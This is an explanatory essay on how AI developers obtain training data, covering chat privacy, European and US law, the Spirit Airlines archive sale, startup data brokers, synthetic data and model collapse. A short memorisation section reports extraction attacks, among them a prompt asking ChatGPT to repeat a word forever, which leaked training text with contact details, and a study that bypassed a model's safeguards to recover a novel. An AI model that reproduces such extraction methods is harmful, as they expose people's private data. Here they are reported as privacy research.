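Suppose the characteristics of two sisters have a correlation of 0.9. Exact knowledge of either sister is worth $100 to the company, but each values her privacy at $200. If only one sister could sell, ℓ would be 0 and she would ask for $100. From her data, the company would learn half of what it wants to know about her and about 40% of what it wants to know about her sister. That is worth $90.50 to the company, less than her price, so it wouldn't buy.

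If the company makes offers to both sisters, each expects the other to sell, which would already leak 0.405 of the information about her. Her own data would add only 0.222, so she accepts about $44. The company gets both sisters' data for $89, less than the $100 that one sister would have charged alone. It learns 0.627 of the information about each sister, which is worth $125 to it in total, and makes a profit of about $37. Each sister loses privacy worth $125 in return for $44, so she is $81 worse off. Together, the company and the sisters lose $125.

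Each sister accepts the low price because she can't take back what the other has revealed, so the price doesn't show that she cares little about privacy. If both refused this price, neither would want to sell alone. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can steer people towards the outcome in which both share. Making sharing the default would help it do so.

Competition between companies doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest an intermediary that would alter each person's data to remove what it reveals about others. That is hard to do with a chat about someone's brother, because the question depends on the information about him.

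The model fits advertising better than AI training. An advertiser wants to predict what a particular person will do, whereas a lab mostly wants its AI model to answer everyone better. The privacy loss from training depends on whether the AI model can later reveal or infer something about a person. But the argument about bargaining power also applies to training, because a lab with hundreds of millions of users can replace one person's conversations with very similar ones, so it has no reason to offer that person much for them.

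### What a model can repeat

Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest, or by looking for prompts that get past its safeguards. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to print training text, including some people's contact details, and the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

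Later safeguards have not fully stopped models from reproducing their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1.

A private chat, however, usually appears only once, while a famous novel appears online in many copies. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it roughly 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. An ordinary chat is therefore much safer than these attacks on novels suggest. Outsiders can't easily test this directly, because they don't know which chats a company has trained on.

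Labs can reduce memorisation by de-duplicating their training data, which means removing repeated passages. In 2022 Katherine Lee and colleagues found that de-duplication made models produce memorised text about ten times less often and reach the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps. But a lab that is short of text may train on its whole collection several times, which brings back some of the repetition. If it makes four passes, the model trains on every private detail four times.

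Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose two training sets differ in only one record. For any set of possible results S, a differentially private method M must satisfy

P(M(first set) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(second set) in S) + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes what the method is likely to produce, and δ allows a tiny chance that this guarantee fails. To achieve this, the developer limits how much any one record can change the parameters and adds random noise to each update. The noise hides individual records but also obscures useful patterns.

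In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy at an ε of 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. No frontier lab would accept such a loss across a whole model. A lab could lose less performance by applying the method only to the training stage that uses chats. VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it would give less protection to a fact that someone mentions in dozens of conversations.

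### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without asking if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own, though those people can object afterwards. Google relies on legitimate interest to train on Gemini chats but asks for consent to train on audio recordings. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that referred to the GDPR claimed a legitimate interest.

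In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis if they pass the test for it in each case. It also said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. The GDPR can therefore apply to a model that has memorised people's details, as well as to its training files.

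Scarcity can help a developer meet the test's second condition. A company that could train equally well on public text would struggle to show that it needs private chats, but its case gets stronger as other sources run out. Good synthetic data would weaken that case again.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write this basis into the GDPR for the development and operation of AI. Companies would still have to weigh people's interests and give everyone an unconditional right to object. A separate exception would cover sensitive data, such as health details, that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. The European Parliament and national governments must agree to the changes. They would give developers more legal certainty, but the brother can't use his right to object if he never learns that he is in the data.

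Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta and X because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It took X to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' public posts to train X's Grok chatbot. X agreed to stop using posts collected between May and August, and made that commitment permanent in September. The commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training data in April 2025.

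Meta paused its European plans in June 2024 at the commission's request, and later added clearer notices and an easier objection form. In May 2025 the commission let Meta train on adults' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI, and asked it to report on whether the safeguards worked. That month a Cologne court refused to block the training, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta had a legitimate interest. In both cases regulators changed how the company collected data and how people could refuse, without requiring it to ask for consent first.

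### US law on changing the terms

King and colleagues describe US privacy law as a patchwork of state laws with no general federal statute. California gives residents the right to delete their data and limit some uses of sensitive information, but doesn't require companies to get consent before training on chats. Another California law, which took effect in 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. King and colleagues expected it to achieve little because the summaries can be very general.

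The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law if it began training AI on customers' data and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. It has made three companies delete models built on improperly obtained personal data, but by 2025 it had not done so with a large chatbot developer. After Anthropic's change, AiNews noted that it was unclear how actively the agency still enforced its warning.

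The warning gives companies a reason to announce changes and apply them only to new data, as Anthropic did. GitHub gave users 30 days' notice and kept earlier opt-outs in force. Companies can take these steps and still make training the default. Changes to secondary documents, such as Microsoft's FAQ, are easier to miss. King and colleagues found that companies usually email customers about changes to the main policy but not about changes to secondary documents.

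### Why business customers get better terms

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, and GitHub exempts its business plans from training. These customers have lawyers and large contracts, and their code or internal plans could help a competitor if a model were trained on them. Under the accounting rule, training on their data would add the loss of those contracts to X. A person with a free account can also leave, but the company would lose little.

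Some businesses don't think the exemption is enough. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on reporting by The Information, describes companies that in 2026 limited which models their employees could use, and for which tasks, because they feared AI developers would learn from their intellectual property. Their concern grew after Anthropic changed the terms for its Fable model in June so that it could retain customers' data, which the company says it does only to check for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI also collect metadata about how customers use their products, though Anthropic says it doesn't train on it.

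Some large customers now insist on "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store their requests. Others run models on servers with no internet connection. Both arrangements protect a company better than a promise not to train on its data, because the developer has no stored chats to use if its policy changes.

The exemption doesn't cover employees who use a personal account for work. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* therefore forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. Otherwise, a programmer who left the default setting unchanged could give GitHub permission to train on the university's code.

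## Buying companies' emails, chats and code

Many businesses refuse to let AI developers train on their data, but others now sell theirs. The seller is often a company that is closing down. Sellers offer emails, chat messages, support tickets, shared documents and source code with its history of changes. Employees wrote most of this for each other.

### What an archive shows an agent

*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (朱, 2026) gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The employee's complaint becomes an IT ticket, engineers discuss the cause on the chat service Slack, someone emails the solution, and GitHub records the change to the code. Together, the four records show how the company found and fixed the fault, which almost no public web page does.

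A developer can train a model to predict each step of such a sequence from the steps before it. It can also recreate the company's software as it was before the repair, let an agent attempt the repair and score the result. Surge AI, a data supplier, buys archives to build practice environments like this. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) summarises the magazine's interview with Nick Heiner, who leads that work. Heiner looks for varied and detailed conversations, and thinks the Slack messages alone of a firm that has them may be worth more than all of another firm's messages, emails and calendars.

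Bobby Samuels, head of the data company Protege, told reporters that AI labs had more or less finished scraping the internet and now needed real interactions between people. According to 朱, Protege handled at least $100 million of data deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Samuels profits from such deals, and MIT Technology Review noted that no company has published a test comparing real archives with other training data. The prices therefore reflect what buyers hope the archives are worth, and nobody outside the labs can check whether the buyers are right.

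### The auction of Spirit Airlines' records

Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, made the largest known sale. It filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026, when about 17,000 people lost their jobs. The bankruptcy court allowed Spirit to sell its assets "free and clear", so a buyer would not inherit other people's claims on them.

The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* reports that Google opened the bidding for the data at $5 million. Mercor, which supplies AI labs with work by hired experts, offered $5.2 million, and then $7 million if it could take the raw data and anonymise it itself. Google won on 14 August with $10 million, and Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million. TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines* mentions a later rival offer of $12.5 million,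 but Google's bid stood.

The Next Web infers from the $7 million offer that Mercor valued the raw data more than the cleaned version. The offer is weak evidence of this, because the bids were rising anyway and Mercor's final bid of $7.5 million was for de-identified data.

PPC Land (2026) went through the contract that Spirit filed with the court. It offered Google these records, among others:

| Records | Amount in the August contract |
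|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million, from 80,000 accounts |
| Microsoft Teams messages | 500 million |
| OneDrive and SharePoint files | 37.7 million |
| IT support tickets | 667,563 |
| Source code | About 30 million lines, with 372,585 recorded changes |
| Employee records | 175,658, going back to 1986 |
| Payroll records | 3.4 million |
| Passenger booking records | 190 million |

### Conflicting counts and the price per message

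Most news reports repeat the figure of 100 million emails. But SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a blog post, cites a November court filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million files.

The August figures for emails and Teams messages were probably rough estimates, because both are round numbers in a list that otherwise gives exact counts of files and tickets. The email figure also seems low. Spread over 80,000 accounts and the roughly eight years the archive covers, 100 million emails is about three per account per week, while the later count of 1.9 billion is about 55. Many accounts existed for only part of that time, but the later count looks more realistic for an office. It may also include duplicates, since an email to 20 colleagues leaves a copy in each mailbox.

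Google paid about 1.7 cents per email or Teams message on the August count and about 0.4 cents on the November count. Both figures assign the whole price to messages and none to the code and flight records. They also exclude the cost of de-identification, which Google pays separately.

If the average message has 50 tokens, the price was between 0.008 and 0.03 cents per token. HarperCollins charged over 100 times as much per token for its books. Google's price was close to the 0.02 cents per token estimated earlier as what a lab short of text should pay for quantity alone. Google therefore paid little or no premium for records of how people work, although a bankrupt airline with two bidders was in a poor position to ask for one.

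### What happened to passengers' data

Reports also disagree about whether the sale included passenger data. Broderick (2026) reports in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* that it included booking and frequent flyer information. PhocusWire lists data from the loyalty programme and website analytics as part of the sale. But Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* reports that passenger profiles and frequent flyer information were not part of the deal.

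The August contract explains most of the confusion. It excluded 97.5 million customer profiles, the records of 50.2 million loyalty members and the website analytics, so the reports that Google was buying loyalty data appear to be wrong. But it included the 190 million booking records, which a contractor would de-identify first. The sale could therefore exclude a customer's profile but include a record of the same person's trip with the name removed. The revised agreement in November excluded Spirit's customer list and personal data, according to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*.

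Spirit has not promised to keep its customer list private, and its contract with Google let it sell the list, including each traveller's yearly spending, to hospitality and travel companies. CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* quotes a court filing in which Spirit's investment banker said the company was marketing the list separately.

### The workers' objection

The August contract excluded information that could reasonably be associated with "a consumer" and anything that applicable law treated as personal data. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, a union, told the court that these protections were designed for customers, although most of the sensitive material concerned employees. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the union wanted Spirit to remove anything that could identify its members, but did not want to stop the sale.

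The contract was ambiguous about employees' data. It borrowed its standard from California's privacy law, which counts any resident of the state as a consumer, including at work. But Spirit had its headquarters in Florida, and most other states' privacy laws exempt employment records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, supported the union in a brief on 1 October, arguing that the contract did not clearly protect employees' data.

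A week later, Members of Congress (2026) wrote to the heads of Google and Spirit. The 121 signatories asked the companies to leave out as much employee information as possible, let workers help design the de-identification, and ban the profiling of groups such as flight attendants. They also wanted records from voluntary safety programmes excluded. Pilots use these programmes to report their own mistakes, and the lawmakers feared that pilots would stop reporting them if the reports could leak.

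Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* that Google replied that it was "not looking to buy any personal information from Spirit". A third party would remove or de-identify such information before Google received anything.

The parties filed a revised agreement on 9 November. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) reports that the agreement excluded medical files, drug and alcohol tests, performance reviews, payroll information and grievance filings. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) also lists safety and disciplinary records and identity documents among the exclusions. Google also accepted stricter de-identification and a review by an independent assessor, whom the union would help choose.

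The lawmakers had also asked for Microsoft 365 content containing flight attendants' information to be excluded from the sale, but Google kept most of the emails and Teams chats. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. The union formally withdrew its objection the same day, on condition that the final order kept the new protections. Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions also withdrew their objections.

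### How the de-identification works

The August contract and the November changes set out this procedure:

1. Spirit leaves out the excluded records and sends the rest to a contractor that Google has chosen or accepted. Google pays the contractor and can comment on its methods.
2. The contractor removes or changes names and other details that point to a person.
3. It estimates the remaining risk that someone could identify a passenger or employee, and the independent assessor examines that estimate.
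4. It certifies that the data meets California's standard for de-identified data, and the federal health privacy standard where that is relevant.
5. Google receives the data and may not try to identify anyone in it. The August contract let Google pass the data on to companies that accept the same restriction.

Without the assessor, Google would have chosen, paid and approved the contractor that was supposed to protect people from Google. The assessor reduces that conflict of interest but cannot remove a difficulty in the contract, which requires the contractor to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. If the contractor replaces a worker's name with the code P-4821 in the staff list, it must use P-4821 in her emails, tickets and work schedules too. Otherwise an agent could not learn how one person's message led to another person's repair.

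Suppose a flight attendant named Ana appears in three sets of records:

| Source | What remains after the contractor removes her name |
|---|---|
| Staff list | P-4821, flight attendant, hired March 2009 |
| Crew schedule | P-4821 worked on the flight that diverted to Denver on 6 June 2024 |
| Teams chat | P-4821 wrote, "Back from surgery, can anyone take my Friday trip?" |

Someone who has the data and remembers that Ana was on the diverted flight can narrow a crew of 4,600 to the four attendants who worked on it. If they also know when she joined, they can probably tell which of the four codes is hers. If 1% of attendants joined in March 2009, the chance that any of her three colleagues on the flight also did is about 3%. The same code then leads them to the chat about her surgery, even though Spirit kept her medical file out of the sale.

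The contractor can make this harder by replacing exact details with broader ones. If the staff list gave only a five-year period in which 20% of attendants joined, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of the other three also matched. Removing flight numbers would help more, but an agent could then learn less about how the airline handled diversions. Giving Ana a different code in each system would remove the links between her records, which are much of what Google paid for. Even then, details in a chat could identify its writer.

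The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* explains that the anonymity of a dataset depends partly on what an attacker already knows. A European plan would make Google share anonymised search data with its rivals, and the scientist, Sergei Vassilvitskii, had warned that people could reverse the anonymisation within two hours. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell finds it convenient that Google trusts anonymisation when it buys data and doubts it when it has to share. Many companies would receive the search data, while Google has promised to keep Spirit's records confidential, but that difference would disappear if someone stole the records. Arjun Bhatnagar, whose company Cloaked sells privacy tools, told Smalley that every copy, licence or breach gives someone another chance to connect the details.

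European regulators adopted a stricter test in July 2026. According to PPC Land, data may not count as anonymous if someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual, even without isolating that person's record. A dataset that keeps its links would have trouble passing this test. The Spirit contract requires only the American standards.

Google says it needs to learn how people do a job and has "no interest" in who they are. That is plausible for training, since knowing Ana's identity would not make an agent better at rearranging crews. But Google's lack of interest does not lower the risk from a breach, and a model trained on the archive could still memorise parts of it.

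### Failed startups, brokers and app developers

Smaller companies sell their records through firms that help startups close down. One of these, SimpleClosure, opened a marketplace called Asset Hub in April 2026. Heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, citing Forbes, reports that SimpleClosure had already sold almost 100 datasets for more than $1 million in total, typically at $10,000 to $100,000 each. If the total was close to $1 million, most datasets sold for prices near the bottom of that range.

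By October, there had been over 150 deals, according to MIT Technology Review. SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year, and 47% of the closures it handled now included a sale of code or data. Keelan Miskell, who closed a cryptocurrency startup, received about $25,000 for its code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its documents and chats.

Some buyers approach companies directly. In December 2025 the training company Turing announced Project Lazarus, a programme to acquire the code and internal documents of defunct startups. In summer 2026 Mercor offered the AI agent startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its records, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot. Warmly's chief executive refused this and several similar offers.

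Brokers quote higher prices to other companies. According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), WIRED saw pitches offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for emails, documents, Slack messages and tickets, and one that mentioned a possible $2 million. The brokers claimed that labs were spending more than $45 billion on private data. Sales pitches are weaker evidence of prices than Spirit's auction or Miskell's sale.

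Google is also trying to buy code from developers who are still in business. In June 2026 it invited some developers of popular Android apps to a confidential pilot that would pay them for sharing their apps' code, including code from abandoned projects. According to SmarterArticles, which credits the story to Jason Koebler of 404 Media, the invitation email did not mention AI, but it linked to a page describing "partnerships to improve our AI products". The developers would keep their rights and could sell the same code to others. Google has not disclosed what it pays.

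The full history of a private codebase shows abandoned attempts, reviewers' criticism and the reasons for odd workarounds. GitHub doesn't train on stored private projects, so a lab that wants these histories has to get them from whoever controls them.

### Whose consent counts

In all these sales the company gives permission. It usually owns the copyright in what its employees write for work, and it controls the accounts. But a company's inbox also holds emails from customers, suppliers and employees' relatives, who normally keep the copyright in their own messages and never had a contract with the buyer. Spirit sold its records "as is", with no promise that using them wouldn't infringe anyone's rights, so Google bears that risk. Attorney Greg Ewing called such data "legally radioactive" in an interview with MIT Technology Review.

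Many employees accept a policy that lets their employer read their work email, but accepting monitoring for security does not necessarily mean agreeing to let a stranger buy the messages years later. "We did not and do not consent," Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said in a statement that CWA published. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data, but that no federal law bans such sales.

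A consent form would not solve the problem, because a worker who needs the job can hardly refuse to sign it. The form also would not cover people outside the company who wrote to its staff. As with users' chats, other people's messages would still reveal much about a worker who withheld their own.

Workers rarely share in the money either. Google's $10 million would come to about $590 each if it were divided equally among the 17,000 people who lost their jobs. In startup closures, the proceeds usually go to senior creditors and investors. Spirit's flight attendants were still waiting for holiday and sick pay in August. Some may therefore eventually receive money from the bankruptcy, but it would be for unpaid wages, not for their data.

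Buyers face less resistance when they get records from companies that have failed. A closed company has no staff left to resign, and most of its former employees have no union to hire lawyers for them. An operating company has more reason to care what its workers think. The Next Web reports that Meta tried to collect this kind of material from its own staff and paused the programme after they revolted.

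Lawmakers in Washington State have proposed a Worker Data Privacy Act that would stop employers from selling or transferring workers' data for AI training, even after de-identification, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mary Fosse, told The Seattle Times that state law lets employers treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". Cherika Carter of the Washington State Labor Council argued that the law should protect all workers, whether or not they have a union.

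Because the bill covers de-identified records, a seller could not avoid it by hiring a contractor who de-identifies them more thoroughly. Wilkins reports that it would also restrict employers who train their own models on workers' communications. That could affect Microsoft, which is headquartered in the state and has trained GitHub's Copilot on its employees' sessions. A state law would not stop labs from buying similar records from employers in other states.

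## Replacing human data with synthetic data and practice tasks

A lab can also have a model write training text. This synthetic data has no outside seller, so the price P is zero and most of the cost is computing power. Practice tasks need no written examples, because the model learns from its own attempts. Both methods still depend on people, who wrote most of the source text for synthetic data and set the practice tasks.

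### Rewriting web pages

In the simplest method, a model rewrites a page the lab already has, for example as a tutorial or a set of questions and answers, and the lab trains on both versions. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a statement that the Delphi method came out of US military work in the 1950s and 1960s. The rewritten version is a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer. It adds no facts, but it gives the model being trained another way to learn the existing ones.

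Rewriting can also supply styles that are rare on the web. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) estimates that conversations make up less than 2.7% of web text, although people mostly use language models by chatting with them. DatologyAI sells data curation to AI developers, so it has an interest in the method looking good. It compared several ways of stretching 10 billion tokens of web text to fill a training run of 20 billion, using models with 1 billion parameters:

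| Training text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same web text twice | 45.5% |
| Web text plus a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Web text plus a model's summaries of it | 46.7% |
| Web text plus BeyondWeb's varied rewrites | 50.4% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text without repetition | 46.2% |

Training on the varied rewrites worked better than training on twice as much human text. But the models that wrote the synthetic text had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so some of the gain may come from their own training data.

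DatologyAI also reports that a model with 8 billion parameters learned 7.7 times faster from the company's mixture than from ordinary web text. That comparison favors the mixture, because the ordinary text was barely filtered and the rewrites started from carefully selected pages. The speedup was 2.7 times over a strong public collection of synthetic text from Nvidia.

In a larger test, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly from Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). With large amounts of training text, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was about 30%, and rewritten text alone was no better than web text. Rewriting with a 70-billion-parameter model worked no better than with an 8-billion-parameter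 one, and sometimes worked worse. These researchers also used unfiltered web text as their baseline, so part of the speedup probably came from cleaning up bad pages.

Neither study subtracted the computing power that the rewriting used. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, add it to the usual formula. If rewrites make up a share R of the training tokens and the rewriter has M parameters, the total is

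C = 6ND + 4MRD

The rewriter uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads and another two for each token it writes. With this compute included, the best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% at 10^22 operations. The largest model trained on that mixture predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 test collections, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. A model can therefore outperform the one that wrote part of its training data, although this one had 13 times as many parameters as its rewriter.

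For mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text reached 100%. But the rewriter had trained on specialised mathematics and code collections that were better than anything in the web pages, so its rewrites probably contained some knowledge from those collections.

A frontier lab has no stronger model to learn from, unless it distils a rival's. To simulate this, Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text and trained the models that rewrote the text on it too. Each rewriting model was no larger than the model it wrote for and had only 1,000 examples of documents rewritten by a stronger model. Mixing original and rewritten text beat repeating the original text at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew.

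Yu and Xiong gave models with up to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the text that the 20-to-1 ratio calls for. Whenever a model stopped improving during training, they retrained the rewriter to produce text that was faithful to its source and covered what the model had not yet learned. With this method, the small collection could replace 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as it could with repetition alone.

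A lab can also get more from its text without rewriting it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens. They trained several models separately, averaged their predictions, and used much stronger regularization to keep each model from fitting its training text too closely. They estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best result. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but a single model trained on the outputs of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

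All these experiments were small. The 200 million tokens are about 1/200,000 of the text in the compute-optimal run described earlier. Developers also use rewriting at much larger scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a collection of 20 trillion. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text and 800 billion of code. If all of these went into the collection, they made up about 40% of it. *BeyondWeb* also names Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report using rewritten text or benefiting from it, but does not give the amounts.

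### Textbooks and invented records

A model can also write about a topic without a source page. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write books on five subjects, including statistics and psychology, for four kinds of reader, from high-school students to researchers. The books total about 32 million tokens.

Text that a model generates without a source is a weaker substitute for human data than rewritten pages are. Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text. Adding textbooks to web text helped in larger training runs, but in small ones the best share of textbooks was often under 5%. Without a source, the generator can draw only on what it learned in training, and it may include invented facts.

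Mathematics and code are more promising areas for synthetic data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) presents a method for turning web documents into mathematics training data. According to Roberts and colleagues, the method's benefits levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) uses a model to write a record of how a programmer could plausibly have built a finished piece of software, including plans and intermediate steps. This expands an average project from about 4,900 tokens to 12,100. The record imitates the private development histories that labs buy from failed companies. But the model has to guess the reasons for each decision, so it can't recover an argument between two engineers that left no trace in the code.

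### Model collapse

If each new model learns from the output of earlier ones, mistakes can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare words, facts and styles disappear first. Later models can produce a narrow range of text that barely resembles the original data.

A bell curve gives a simple example. One draws n numbers from the curve, calculates their average and their variance, which measures how spread out they are, and fits a new curve to those two values. One then draws n numbers from the new curve and repeats the process. The usual fit, which divides the sum of squared distances from the average by n, slightly underestimates the spread, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true centre. The expected variance after t rounds is

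(1 − 1/n)^t × the original variance

With 100 numbers per round, it falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. Larger samples slow the decline. With a million numbers per round, reaching 37% would take a million rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues use a corrected formula that divides by n − 1. This keeps the expected variance constant, but the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because most sequences of curves become narrow, while a few become extremely wide and keep the average constant. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that the expected standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shrinks even with the corrected formula.

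Text can lose rare facts in the same way. Suppose a fact appears in one in 10,000 documents, and each model trains on 10,000 documents generated by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that the fact is missing from the first set, and a model trained without it can't pass it on to the next.

Shumailov and colleagues also trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

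### What happens when developers keep the old data

The worst results assume that developers throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything and adding each new synthetic dataset to it. They analysed a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first round has error E, the expected errors after n rounds are

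replacing the data: E × n

keeping the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Replacing the data each round adds the same amount of squared error every time. When all the data stays, the dataset added in round i makes up only 1/i of the collection, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the original if the data is replaced and 1.63 times if it is kept.

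Experiments with language models of up to 125 million parameters gave similar results. Replacing the data made each generation worse, but the loss stayed the same or fell when the data was kept. The "real" data was children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiments did not test the full variety of human writing. With image generators, keeping the data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the faces generated by later models lost details such as glasses.

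Researchers also disagree about what collapse means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of rare cases. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, since developers keep their old data and improve its quality, but they still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat that could harm marginalised groups most. Some of them also worked on the 2024 reply, so they are partly defending their own results.

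Later work has made the conditions more precise. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied.

A lab can therefore avoid a general collapse by keeping its human archive and limiting the share of synthetic text, but it still has a reason to pay for text it knows people wrote. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages collected before 2023 to reduce model-written text in their human data. As the web fills with synthetic text, old archives should become more valuable, as should new records that sellers can prove came from people.

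### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a lab can throw away bad synthetic data automatically. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a loop in which a model generates examples from a small starting set and the developer filters and scores them. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes many solutions and the lab trains on those that reach the correct answer. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 64 attempts.

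Training only on answers that pass a checker differs from training on everything the model writes because the checker adds information the model did not have. But the filter depends on the checker's accuracy. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and the model is right 5% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

Reinforcement learning uses the failed attempts too. In one common version, a model attempts the same task eight times and a program scores each attempt 1 or 0. If two succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the attempts that scored above the average more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from those attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in only about 8% of groups of eight. Labs therefore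 need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and harder ones as their models improve.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 mathematics problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The models had no human proof to copy. They had still learned from extensive human mathematics, and the result doesn't show how much of their ability came from reinforcement learning. But it is strong evidence that a shortage of human solutions need not stop progress in a field where a computer can check the answers.

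Code is similar because automated tests can check it, though faulty code can pass incomplete tests. A lab has a weaker check if the same model writes and reviews the code, since the model may miss its own mistakes.

### Tasks commissioned from experts

For work that no program can fully check, labs hire experts through firms such as Mercor and Surge AI. The expert supplies a realistic task, the documents needed to do it, and often an example of a good answer or a list of what one must contain. Another model can then score attempts against the list. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare the pricing to consulting, with an hourly rate for the expert and an extra charge for the platform that organises and checks the work.

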